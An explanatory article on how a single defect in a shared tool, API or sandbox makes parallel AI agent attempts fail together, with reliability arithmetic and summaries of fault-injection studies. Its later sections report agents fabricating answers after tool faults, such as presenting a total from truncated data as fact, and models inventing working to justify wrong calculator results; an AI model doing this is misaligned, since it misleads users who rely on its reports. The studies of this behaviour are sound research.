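# Shared tool, API and environment faults in parallel AI agents

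## Parallel agents and what they share

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a command line and reading what they return. The same agent can do well on one run and badly on the next, so developers often start several agents on the same task at once and select among the results, hoping that the runs go wrong in different ways. But the runs usually call the same tools, read the same data and work in identically configured computer environments, so one defect in any of these can spoil all the runs.

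An attempt is one complete run of an agent on a task, and parallel attempts are several runs on the same task. The execution layer is everything outside the model that an attempt relies on. A shared fault is a single defect in the execution layer that affects several attempts.

Suppose five agents are each asked how many records in a catalogue of 400 biological samples have passed quality control and come from a tumour. The agents cannot look at the records. They can only send conditions to the catalogue's API (application programming interface, which lets one program request data from another) and read back a count. In the catalogue, 230 records have passed quality control, and 90 of those come from a tumour. The API has a bug and ignores the tumour condition, so it returns 230 to every agent, along with the status code 200, which web servers use to signal success. All five agents therefore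 report 230 when the correct answer is 90.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) built such a catalogue in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* to test agents one at a time; the five parallel agents and the figures 90 and 230 are added here for illustration. The defect is realistic, since 11 of the 15 public research APIs they probed returned a wrong result and no error for at least one plausible mistake in a request. Often the cause was a misnamed filter. For example, the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information returns the unfiltered count without a warning if a request contains "organism=human" instead of "human[orgn]" inside the search term. An error in the documentation can therefore do as much damage as a server bug, because five agents that read the same page are likely to send the same wrong filter name.

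### How an agent works, step by step

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The two take turns:

1. The harness assembles a text for the model, with the task, a description of the tools and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model writes either a tool call or a final answer.
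3. If it wrote a tool call, the harness carries the call out, usually inside a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment, often a container (a lightweight package that holds a program and the files it needs).
4. The tool sends its request, for example over the network to an API, and receives a reply.
5. The harness adds the reply to the text, and the loop starts again.

Many harnesses also prompt the model to write out a plan before each call. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as a cycle of planning, acting and observing. In the tests by Dip and colleagues, the model wrote one command per turn and had at most 16 turns.

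The model can access the catalogue only through the text that arrives in step 5. In the example, that text contains a well-formed reply, a success code and the number 230. As Dip and colleagues point out, inspecting such a reply cannot reveal the fault; detecting it takes further queries to the same API. An agent that requested only the quality-controlled records would get 230 again, and the identical result would be a clue, but the task includes no instruction to make that query.

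Wang and colleagues use three terms from the study of dependable computing to distinguish the stages of this case. The fault is the cause, here the ignored condition. The error is the resulting deviation in the agent's working state, here the number 230 in the text the model reads. The failure is the wrong answer that reaches the user.

### Why developers run several attempts

Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so two runs of the same agent can diverge within a sentence. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured this divergence with six models on 24 multi-step tasks. Two runs of the same task, both with working tools, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Parallel attempts make use of this variation, since one run may avoid a mistake that another makes.

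Developers commonly turn several attempts into one result in one of two ways. If a program can check the work, as a test suite checks code, the developer can keep any attempt that passes. One good attempt is then enough, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If no program can check the work, the developer can take a majority vote, choosing the answer that most attempts give. Reid and colleagues note that voting can correct individual agents' errors, much as combining several models makes machine-learning systems more accurate. According to Wang and colleagues, voting depends on diversity, and agreement among copies does not make the copies correct.

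With the catalogue fault, all five attempts answer 230, so the vote selects the wrong answer. Because the vote is unanimous, that answer looks better supported than a right answer chosen by a split vote. The other method's result depends on the check. A check that the answer is a whole number between 0 and 400 accepts all five attempts. So does a check that sends the query to the API a second time, because the API returns 230 again. Each attempt is then a spurious success, meaning that it is recorded as successful because of a fault, although the agent did not do the task as intended. A check that counted the records directly in the database would reject all five. That is safer, but the four additional attempts would not have helped.

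### What parallel attempts have in common

A shared fault can occur in the API or elsewhere, because each tool call also depends on many other components, most of which serve every attempt.

| Component | What it does | How one defect reaches all five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool code | Turns the model's call into a request and the reply into text | A bug drops the second condition before the request leaves |
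| API and its documentation | Supply the data and the rules for requesting it | The server ignores a condition, or the documentation contains a wrong filter name |
| Credentials and quota | Identify the caller and cap the number of requests | The common access key expires, or the agents together use up the hourly allowance |
| Cache | Keeps copies of earlier replies to save time | The cache repeats one wrong reply to every agent that sends the same query |
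| Container image | Serves as the template for each sandbox | A library missing from the image is missing from every sandbox |
| Host | The machine on which the sandboxes run | Memory runs out while all five agents are working |
| Network rules | Determine which addresses a sandbox may reach | One rule blocks the catalogue's address for every sandbox |

Parallel attempts can share a single resource or use separate copies of it. If they share a resource, such as an API server, quota, cache or host, they can also interfere with each other. For example, a quota of 100 requests an hour may be enough for one agent but not for five. If each attempt has its own copy of, say, a container image or a piece of tool code, the copies don't interfere with each other, but they have the same defects.

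Each attempt usually has its own context (the text the model has read and written so far), its own random word choices, and its own sandbox files and running programs. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends starting every attempt from a clean environment, because leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make attempts fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent, or inflate their scores. Dip and colleagues likewise reset all eight services in their benchmark before each task. Such resets keep attempts from contaminating one another, but if the image used to create the sandboxes has a defect, every sandbox will have the same defect.

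A fault in a shared component also harms only the attempts that use that component. In some trials, Kraishan removed a tool or renamed one of its parameters, choosing a tool from the task's reference solution so that the agent would need it. Even so, agents encountered the fault in only 71% of the trials with a missing tool and 74% of those with a renamed parameter. In the rest, they did not call the affected tool after the fault was introduced. The five catalogue agents cannot avoid the API in this way, because it is their only way to reach the records.

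### Loud and silent, transient and persistent faults

A loud fault produces an error message, a timeout or a refusal, while a silent fault produces a result that looks valid and carries no error signal. Kraishan's experiment included three loud faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a rejected parameter name) and one silent fault, which altered a correct result but kept its form, for instance by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. Even an empty result can hide a silent fault. In *SilentProbe*, a study of production APIs that agents use as tools, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) observe that no HTTP status code (the number a web server sends with each reply) distinguishes "no matches" from "this filter is not supported here".

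Whether a fault is loud can also depend on the harness. If the harness catches a timeout and passes the model an empty list, a fault that was loud at the API becomes silent for the model.

Faults differ in duration too. A transient fault clears, so that a repeated call succeeds, while a persistent fault recurs each time. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, crossed the two distinctions to build a benchmark called ToolMaze, under the names explicit and implicit, transient and permanent. Their transient faults affect only the first call to a tool, and their permanent faults affect every call. Applied to the catalogue, the same grid looks like this:

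| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Loud** | The API times out while its server restarts; the next call works | The API refuses every request because the access key has expired |
| **Silent** | One part of the database is briefly offline, and the API returns the count for the rest as if it were complete | The API ignores one condition and returns 230 every time |

The right response differs from cell to cell. An agent that meets a transient fault should repeat the call. If the fault is persistent, as Zhu and colleagues set out, the agent has to find another route to the result, or stop and say so if there is none. When a fault is silent, the agent has no reason to do either until it suspects that something is wrong. The catalogue example belongs in the worst cell because nothing prompts the agents to retry, a retry would return 230, and no other tool holds the data.

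When agents run in parallel, a transient fault can affect every attempt, as a persistent one would. A single agent can recover from a thirty-second outage by waiting and trying again. But if five agents start together and call the API within the same few seconds, the outage hits all of them, and any that give up after one error fail. If the five attempts were spread over an afternoon, the outage would affect at most one of them.

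### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers knew this problem long before AI agents existed. They call it a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several redundant parts fail. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which can do the job alone. If each pump fails once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If both pumps also draw their power from one switchboard that fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair fails about 11 times in 10,000, almost always because of the switchboard. Adding a third pump on the same switchboard lowers the figure only to about 10. Wang and colleagues give the general rule for two checks on an agent's work: the probability that both miss an error is Pr(M₁) × Pr(M₂ | M₁), the chance that the first check misses it times the chance that the second misses it given that the first has. The value of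 a second check therefore depends on how often it misses errors that the first one missed, which its average accuracy may not predict well. The same is true of a second attempt. In the catalogue example, the API is the shared cause, and given that one agent has reported 230, the chance that the next one does the same is close to one.

### Other reasons why attempts fail together

Five agents may all give a wrong answer because they run on the same model and make the same mistake, so their errors do not prove a fault in the execution layer. Suppose that the API works, but the model takes "passed quality control" to mean "has an entry for quality control" and sends the wrong condition. The API then returns the correct count for that condition, and the five agents agree on a wrong answer. Reid and colleagues call this pattern monoculture collapse. Their example is an imagined fraud-detection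 system in which five specialised agents, all variants of one base model, overlook the same new scheme and report high confidence because none of them disagrees. Repairing the tools would not help in such cases, but changing the model might. Reid and colleagues caution, however, that different base models often share training data and design, and therefore some blind spots.

The task may also be too hard. If the question required expert judgement about ambiguous tissue descriptions, all five agents might fail even with every tool working. Their wrong answers would probably scatter, though, whereas a fault like the one in the catalogue pushes every attempt towards the same number. A loud fault is harder to tell from difficulty by the results alone, because both may leave five attempts with no answer. As a rule of thumb for strong models, Anthropic's engineers say that when none of 100 attempts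 succeeds, the most likely explanation is a broken task rather than an incapable agent. For example, a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for it in one place.

People who read the records afterwards can easily confuse these causes. Wang and colleagues searched a public collection of failed agent runs that included 58 by Magentic-One, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. In 26 of the 58 runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the work. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of the 25. The runs were at different tasks, so they were not strictly parallel attempts, but the same type of interruption and the same harness behaviour led to all 25 answers.

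The causes can also combine. The bug is in the catalogue, but a careful agent could have noticed it by comparing a few counts and seeing that the second condition made no difference. If all five agents run on a model that seldom makes such comparisons, they are likely to all miss the bug, while a more varied group might have included an agent that caught it. Using a different model for some agents can therefore help even when the fault is in a shared tool.

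## How one shared fault limits repeated attempts

Suppose a developer runs k attempts at one task. With probability c, a persistent fault is present and every attempt fails. Otherwise the tools work, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. For a developer who can recognise a success, this gives

pass@k = (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)

The factor 1 − c is the chance that the tools work. The other factor, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts avoids a mistake of its own when the tools work. It quickly approaches 1 as k grows, but 1 − c stays the same, so pass@k can never exceed 1 − c.

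If c = 0.1 and p = 0.7, a single attempt succeeds 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time. The table compares these attempts with fully independent ones that have the same success rate.

| Attempts | All fail, with the shared fault | All fail, independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.005% |

A developer who measured only the 63% success rate and assumed that attempts fail independently would underestimate the risk that all five attempts fail by a factor of almost 15. Five more attempts would double the cost and lower the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points. Halving c, the probability of the shared fault, would lower the failure rate from 10.2% to 5.2%.

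In this model, c applies to the whole batch of attempts. If an API is broken one day in ten and all five attempts run on the same day, c is 0.1. If each attempt ran on its own randomly chosen day, the API would be broken just as often, but the right-hand column would apply.

Retries within a single attempt have the same limit. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, consider an agent that tries each step up to r times, with a chance δ of a correct result on each try. It completes the step with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ʳ. In their example of a six-step purchase with δ = 0.9, an agent that tries each step once completes all six 53% of the time. Allowing three tries per step would raise that to 99.4%, provided that the agent notices each failure and the tries are independent. If failures are persistent, retries return the same result as the first try, and the figure stays at 53%.

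Real pass@k curves also rise more slowly than independence predicts, though shared faults need not be the reason. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of software problems from GitHub. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, while another went from 63.5% to 76.2%. If every attempt at every task had had the same independent chance of success, five attempts would have solved about 88% and 99%. The weaker agent also solved 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with the 0.5% expected under the same assumption. Large differences in difficulty between tasks would produce both results, even if the tools worked perfectly.

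### Correlation and the effective number of attempts

One way to summarise the dependence between attempts is their correlation, which is 0 for independent attempts and 1 for attempts that always succeed or fail together. In the model, two attempts both succeed only if the tools work, which gives (1 − c)p² = 0.441. Independent attempts would both succeed with probability 0.63² = 0.397. The difference, 0.044, is the covariance, and it equals c(1 − c)p². Dividing by the variance of a single attempt, 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233, gives the correlation r:

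r = cp / (1 − (1 − c)p) ≈ 0.19

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical study of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, uses this correlation to calculate an effective number of voters. When k voters have pairwise correlation r, the share that is right varies as much as it would among k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent voters. For the five attempts here, that is about 2.8. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is about 5.3 here. Aksu notes that with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters have an effective number of about ten.

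Putting the effective number of attempts into the formula for pass@k understates the chance that every attempt fails. With 2.8 independent attempts that each succeed 63% of the time, the chance is 5.9%, but the true figure for the five attempts is 10.2%. The error grows with more attempts. At an effective number of 5.3, the formula gives about 0.5%, while the shared fault keeps the true rate at 10% or above.

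The effective number describes the spread of the vote share, which depends only on how attempts behave in pairs. Pass@k depends on how often all k attempts fail together, which pairwise behavior does not determine. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, construct two cases in which three components each succeed 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together equally often in both. Yet all three fail together 26.5% of the time in one case and, by the same arithmetic, 20.4% in the other. A developer who wants to know how far retries can help therefore needs an estimate of c, which a measured correlation doesn't provide.

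### The floor under a majority vote

A shared fault also limits majority votes. Aksu's theorem covers any circumstance that all voters share, such as a working or broken API. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the total probability of the circumstances in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

The proof is by cases, one for each state. Within a state, the voters are independent and equally accurate, so by the law of large numbers the share of right votes approaches their accuracy. A large majority vote is therefore almost always right in states where accuracy is above one half and almost always wrong in states where it is below. The theorem excludes states where accuracy is exactly one half. Averaged over the states, the error rate approaches the probability of a state with accuracy below one half, which is the floor. In the model above,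 accuracy is 70% when the tools work and zero when they do not, so the floor is c, or 10%.

A milder shared fault may leave no error floor. If the fault lowered accuracy from 70% to 55%, the attempts would still be correlated, but a large enough vote would overcome their errors.

A small trial of voting could miss the shared fault entirely. In the model, a majority of five attempts is wrong 24.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for independent attempts with the same average accuracy of 63%. The model's majority does better here because its attempts are 70% accurate whenever the tools work, and voting improves accuracy more at 70% than at 63%. With 101 attempts, the independent majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, while the majority with the shared fault is still wrong 10% of the time.

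The threshold of one half applies when there are two possible answers, or when the winner needs more than half the votes. If the most common answer wins and the wrong answers differ from one another, a right answer with 40% of the votes can still win. The catalogue bug removes this advantage because it leads every agent to the same wrong number.

If the shared fault is in the model rather than a tool, a minority of agents may still reach the right answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds the step where the agents' arguments diverge and has another model judge the evidence there. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, this recovered the right answer in 65% of cases, while a majority vote would by definition recover none. The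 method depends on a correct minority, so it can't help when a shared fault has made every attempt wrong.

The error floor set by a shared failure can be much larger than the ordinary error of a majority vote. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated the exact error rates for nine workers who each answer yes or no. Each worker is ordinarily wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared failure, such as a misleading source, raises that to 80%. The majority would be wrong in 1.96% of cases if shared failures never occurred. With them, it is wrong in 11.57% of all cases, and about 9.8 points of that come from the shared failure. Voting is still worthwhile, since a single worker would be wrong 26% of the time, but a tenth or eleventh worker would add very little.

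### What agreement proves

Five matching answers look like strong evidence. Their actual weight depends on what else could have made the attempts agree.

Suppose a shared fault is present in 5% of cases and always leads to the same wrong value. When the tools work, each attempt is right 85% of the time, and wrong answers vary so much that the chance of five matching is negligible. Five attempts can then agree either because the tools work and all five are right, which has probability 0.95 × 0.85⁵ = 0.42, or because the fault is present, which has probability 0.05. If all five agree, the chance that they are wrong is therefore 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.42) = 10.6%.

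The same calculation for one attempt gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.85) = 5.8%. This figure leaves out ordinary mistakes, so it applies only to an answer that has passed a check able to catch them. Without such a check, a single answer is wrong 19.25% of the time, with 5 points from the fault and 14.25 from ordinary mistakes. Agreement among all five attempts removes the ordinary mistakes but not the fault. It also filters out more than half of the cases with working tools, because all five attempts are right in only 44% of them, so the fault accounts for a larger share of the answers that remain.

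Unanimous answers are wrong more often as the number of attempts grows, 21% of the time with ten attempts and 58% with twenty. Twenty attempts that are each right 85% of the time would rarely all agree by chance, so when they do, a shared fault is the more likely explanation.

According to a rule in Aksu's work, a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which it accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A further attempt acts as such a check if the developer accepts the answer only when the new attempt matches it. The new attempt matches a right answer 85% of the time and the wrong value the fault produces every time, so the ratio is 0.85. Because the ratio is below 1, each new match makes the answer slightly less likely to be right.

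A check that avoids the faulty tool is far more useful. If a direct count in the database confirmed 95% of right answers and only 5% of the fault's wrong values, the ratio would be 19, and one such check would reduce the 5.8% to about 0.3%. Aksu also proves that checks that rely on the same evidence cannot, together, beat the best decision based on that evidence. If that evidence is one wrong reply from an API, reading it five times adds no information. Similarly, Ding and Wang's measure of an environment's quality compares responses with an independent source, so a service that always returns the same incorrect response scores zero even though it is perfectly consistent.

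The same effect appears in Krishnamaneni and Kurni's nine-worker model, which uses less extreme assumptions. When the shared failure raises each worker's error rate to 80%, unanimous verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, slightly less often than all verdicts. When it raises the rate to 90%, unanimous verdicts are wrong 24.28% of the time, about twice the 11.75% for all verdicts. The nine workers agree on 39% of cases during this stronger failure, compared with only 13% under ordinary conditions, when each is right 80% of the time.

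The severity of a shared failure affects which verdicts a developer should check. Suppose a separate verifier, wrong 2% of the time, decides about a quarter of the cases. If workers err 80% of the time during the shared failure, checking close votes, the usual instinct, leaves an error rate of 7.93%, compared with 9.06% for checking cases at random. If workers err 90% of the time, checking close votes leaves 9.98% and random checks leave 9.41%. The best policy in that case checks unanimous votes first and leaves 6.73%. These figures assume that the verifier stays reliable during the shared failure. If it is always wrong then, and workers err 80% of the time, checking every case leaves 11.80% of verdicts wrong, slightly more than with no checks.

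### When the fault reaches only some attempts

So far we have assumed that every attempt meets the fault, but some attempts may never call the broken tool. Let h be the chance that a fault, if present, reaches a given attempt, and assume that attempts it doesn't reach work normally. Take h = 0.7, close to the 71% and 74% that Kraishan measured for two kinds of tool fault.

In the agreement example, with its 5% fault rate and 85% accuracy, the chance that the answer is wrong is now 4.1% after one attempt and 2.0% after five that agree, again leaving out ordinary mistakes. Agreement is reassuring here because five attempts are unlikely to all meet the fault. Each further match multiplies the odds of a fault by roughly h/0.85, where h is the chance that the fault reaches an attempt. Agreement is therefore a warning sign only if h is above 0.85, the rate at which working tools give right answers.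 A bug in the only API that holds the data easily meets that condition, but a broken optional tool may not.

Retries benefit even more. With c = 0.1 and p = 0.7 as before, but h = 0.7, the chance that all five attempts fail is 3.3% instead of 10.2%. With ten attempts, it falls to 0.9%. Pass@k no longer has a ceiling below 100%, because with enough attempts one will avoid the fault and succeed.

The minimum error rate of a majority vote does not change, however. When the fault is present, an attempt gives the right answer only if it avoids the fault and makes no mistake, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. Because this is well below one half, a large vote is wrong whenever the fault is present, or 10% of the time. A large vote could overcome the fault only if it reached fewer than about 29% of attempts. Variety in how agents approach a task therefore helps a developer who can check each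 result much more than one who counts votes.

### Measured co-failure

Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks to two agents that ran on the same small Mistral model, and a fixed program scored each agent's work. One agent failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the other on 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but they failed together on 36.3%. Of the tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 90%.

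These attempts ran in sequence rather than in parallel. The first agent passed its work to the second, so an early mistake could cause a later one. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested arrangements in which no agent saw another's output, and the association remained strong. In one of them, two workers using the same model both failed on 83 to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Copied mistakes therefore do not fully explain the association, though they may well have raised the figures in the handoff.

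Correlated failures make redundancy less useful. For three workers that each succeed 61% of the time, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that a two-out-of-three vote would fail 33.8% of the time under independence and about 37% with correlation of the size they measured. One worker alone fails 39% of the time, so with that correlation the two extra workers reduce the failure rate by about two percentage points. The 37% is an illustration, since figures for pairs of workers do not determine the result for three. The same correlation helps in a chain where both agents must succeed. Both succeeded on 59.7% of the tasks, compared with the 38.1% expected under independence.

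In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents to repeat a well-known experiment from 1986. In that experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 programmers the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The resulting programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron and colleagues gave the specification to coding agents in 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, then ran the 48 programs that passed 200 screening tests on a million random inputs.

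At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the failures involved two of the specification's 15 conditions. Both conditions require the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Programs written in different languages by different agent systems made this mistake on the same inputs.

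Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority output of each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. But if two of the three programs share the circle mistake, their wrong output becomes the majority. At the 95th percentile, a group failed 419 times and a single program 429 times, so voting prevented almost no failures there.

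Neither result shows what caused the joint failures. If 38% of the Mistral agents' tasks were so hard that any agent would fail on 98% of them, and the rest were so easy that no agent would ever fail, two agents with different models and separate tools would each fail on 37.2% of the tasks and fail together on 36.5%, almost exactly as observed. A tool that was down during the same 38% of the tasks or a blind spot in the model could produce the same figures, so joint failure rates alone cannot distinguish these causes. The beta-factor model, which engineers use to divide failures into individual and common ones, does not by itself identify the common cause either.

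Separating the causes requires changing one while holding the others fixed. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the model by running the second agent in the handoff on Google's Gemma. The two agents still failed together on 33.1% of the tasks, against an expected 14.0%. The association between their failures dropped clearly on a measure that does not depend on how often each agent fails, so the shared model was part of the cause. Much of the association remained, and task difficulty and the handoff itself are obvious candidates for the rest. Gemma may also differ from the Mistral model in ability, which the experiment could not separate from a difference in blind spots. Ron and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they read the programs and traced the faults to a difficult specification and a common geometrical error. They point out that they did not test network outages or crashes of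 external tools. Neither study deliberately broke a shared tool, so neither provides an estimate of c for the execution layer.

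## What agents do when a tool fails or returns a wrong value

An experimenter can separate the effect of a broken tool from that of a hard task or a weak model by breaking the tool on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. A layer of software between the agent and its tools lets most calls through but returns an error or a wrong value at a chosen call. The experimenter then compares the run with one in which every tool worked. Engineers have long tested ordinary software this way, and some companies deliberately cause failures in live services to find weaknesses before customers do. Those tests measure whether a system recovers. Kraishan points out that an experimenter can also measure whether a language model noticed the fault, because the model writes about what it is doing.

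Measuring how often agents notice faults also requires fault-free runs, because an agent that flags every result would otherwise seem good at detecting them. In Kraishan's trials, agents treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of successful tool calls.

### From a broken calculator to working agents

In an early experiment, Sun, Min and colleagues (*Tools Fail*, 2024) gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a wrong calculator result. The result had a wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign. The models often copied it, sometimes inventing working to justify it, and their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator.

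A warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. Spotting a wrong result was also easier than replacing it. When Sun and colleagues made half of the results correct and asked the models only to accept or reject each one, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged 92% correctly without any warning. When warned, the smaller models also rejected many correct results.

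These models are long out of date, and their task was easier than most tool use because a model that can multiply can check a calculator's answer itself. An agent that asks a database for a count has to look for a second source to check the result. The models also had only one result to examine. In later experiments, agents make a series of calls towards a goal without being told which result to check. Those experiments also include faults that produce explicit errors, for comparison, and track what the agent does next.

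### Loud and silent faults compared

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with the six models, 24 tasks and four faults described earlier, and analysed 1,694 after excluding those in which the agent never encountered the planned fault. A separate model was given one tool result and the agent's next words, without being told whether there had been a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its verdicts matched a human reader's in 86% of the cases both judged.

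Agents reacted to 91.3% of the loud faults but only 58.8% of the silent ones. The rates for the three loud faults were within half a percentage point of one another, although a timeout calls for a retry, a missing tool for a new plan and a renamed parameter for a corrected call. All three produce an error message, so agents seem to respond to the message more than to the content of a result. Timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the same step of a run, so timing doesn't explain the gap between them.

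Agents in those trials still reached the fault by different paths. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by giving every model the same recorded history up to a chosen point in an e-commerce workflow. At that point the record contains the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure, and the agent then continues freely. The benchmark has 167 such points, each in all three versions. In one illustration, a tool labels a user who mainly watches local football as interested in "blockchain" because one video mentioned blockchain-based fan tokens.

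Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Depending on the model, agents completed 72 to 83% of the tasks when the tool returned the correct value, 51 to 56% after an explicit failure, and 28 to 40% after a silent error. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most resilient, but its success rate after a silent error was barely half its normal rate.

Agents noticed the silent errors in only 21 to 34% of runs. This is well below Kraishan's 58.8%, but Zhang and colleagues counted an error as noticed only if the agent also did something about it. Their agents had inherited the wrong value as part of a finished record, which may make it seem less open to question than a fresh reply.

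Results also depended on the kind of error. When the wrong value was a category that was too broad or too narrow, agents noticed it 10% of the time and completed 14% of the tasks. They noticed wrong numbers 34% of the time but completed only 22% of those tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category may look odd only to a reader who keeps the rest of the case in mind.

### When agents make up an answer

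An agent that can't complete a task because of a fault may say so, or it may give a wrong answer as fact. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) calls the first an honest failure and the second a fabrication. The paper's test environment, RetryRealistic, gives agents eight tools that work on real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, so a "permission denied" message comes from the operating system. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and a second way to reach it if the usual one fails. The tasks need a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task.

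Kaynar and colleagues injected nine types of fault and ran every suitable combination of task and fault three times with each of four agents, for a total of 2,100 runs. Another model compared the agents' final answers with the known answers.

| Agent | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
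| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a high recovery rate does not guarantee honest failures. The type of fault made a larger difference:

| Fault | If the agent repeats the call | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | Truncated again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
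| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command fails | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
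| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Truncated data produced the most fabrication in every agent. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger because it includes runs in which the agent never encountered the fault or there was nothing to truncate, such as a result with a single row.

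The table alone does not prove that the data caused the fabrication, because different faults affected different tasks and agents also make ordinary mistakes. To test this, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the broken call the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 25% with partial data and zero with the unavailability message.

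Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data on first contact, does not repeat the call or mention a problem, and bases its answer on that data. After persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs and admitted failure in 82.2%, which counts against the alternative they considered, that agents retry repeatedly and finally invent something. With truncated or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Too few agents repeated the call more than once to show whether that helps, and with these faults the repeated call would have returned bad data again.

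When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. An instruction never to invent a value lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall, but not on truncated data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats truncated data as complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

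### From noticing a fault to recovering

An agent that notices a silent fault still has to find the correct value and use it. When Zhang and colleagues' agents noticed the error, they completed 65.5% of tasks if they called the source tool again and 38.7% if they did not. Some of the agents that called the tool again failed after using the recovered evidence at first but later replacing it with a rule of their own. Others added claims that the evidence did not support.

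Every task in *RITE* is recoverable because a repeated call to the source tool returns the correct value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a lasting or system-wide fault may instead require an independent source, another tool or a person. An agent that repeated its query to the catalogue API in the earlier example would get the same reply and might even take it as confirmation.

Models trained to reason at length were no better at noticing faults. Kraishan compared them with ordinary instruction-following models from the same Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen, and three pairs are too few to establish a general rule. RetryRealistic found that written reasoning helped, but it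 tested this by removing the reasoning from one model, not by switching to a model trained differently, so the two results are compatible.

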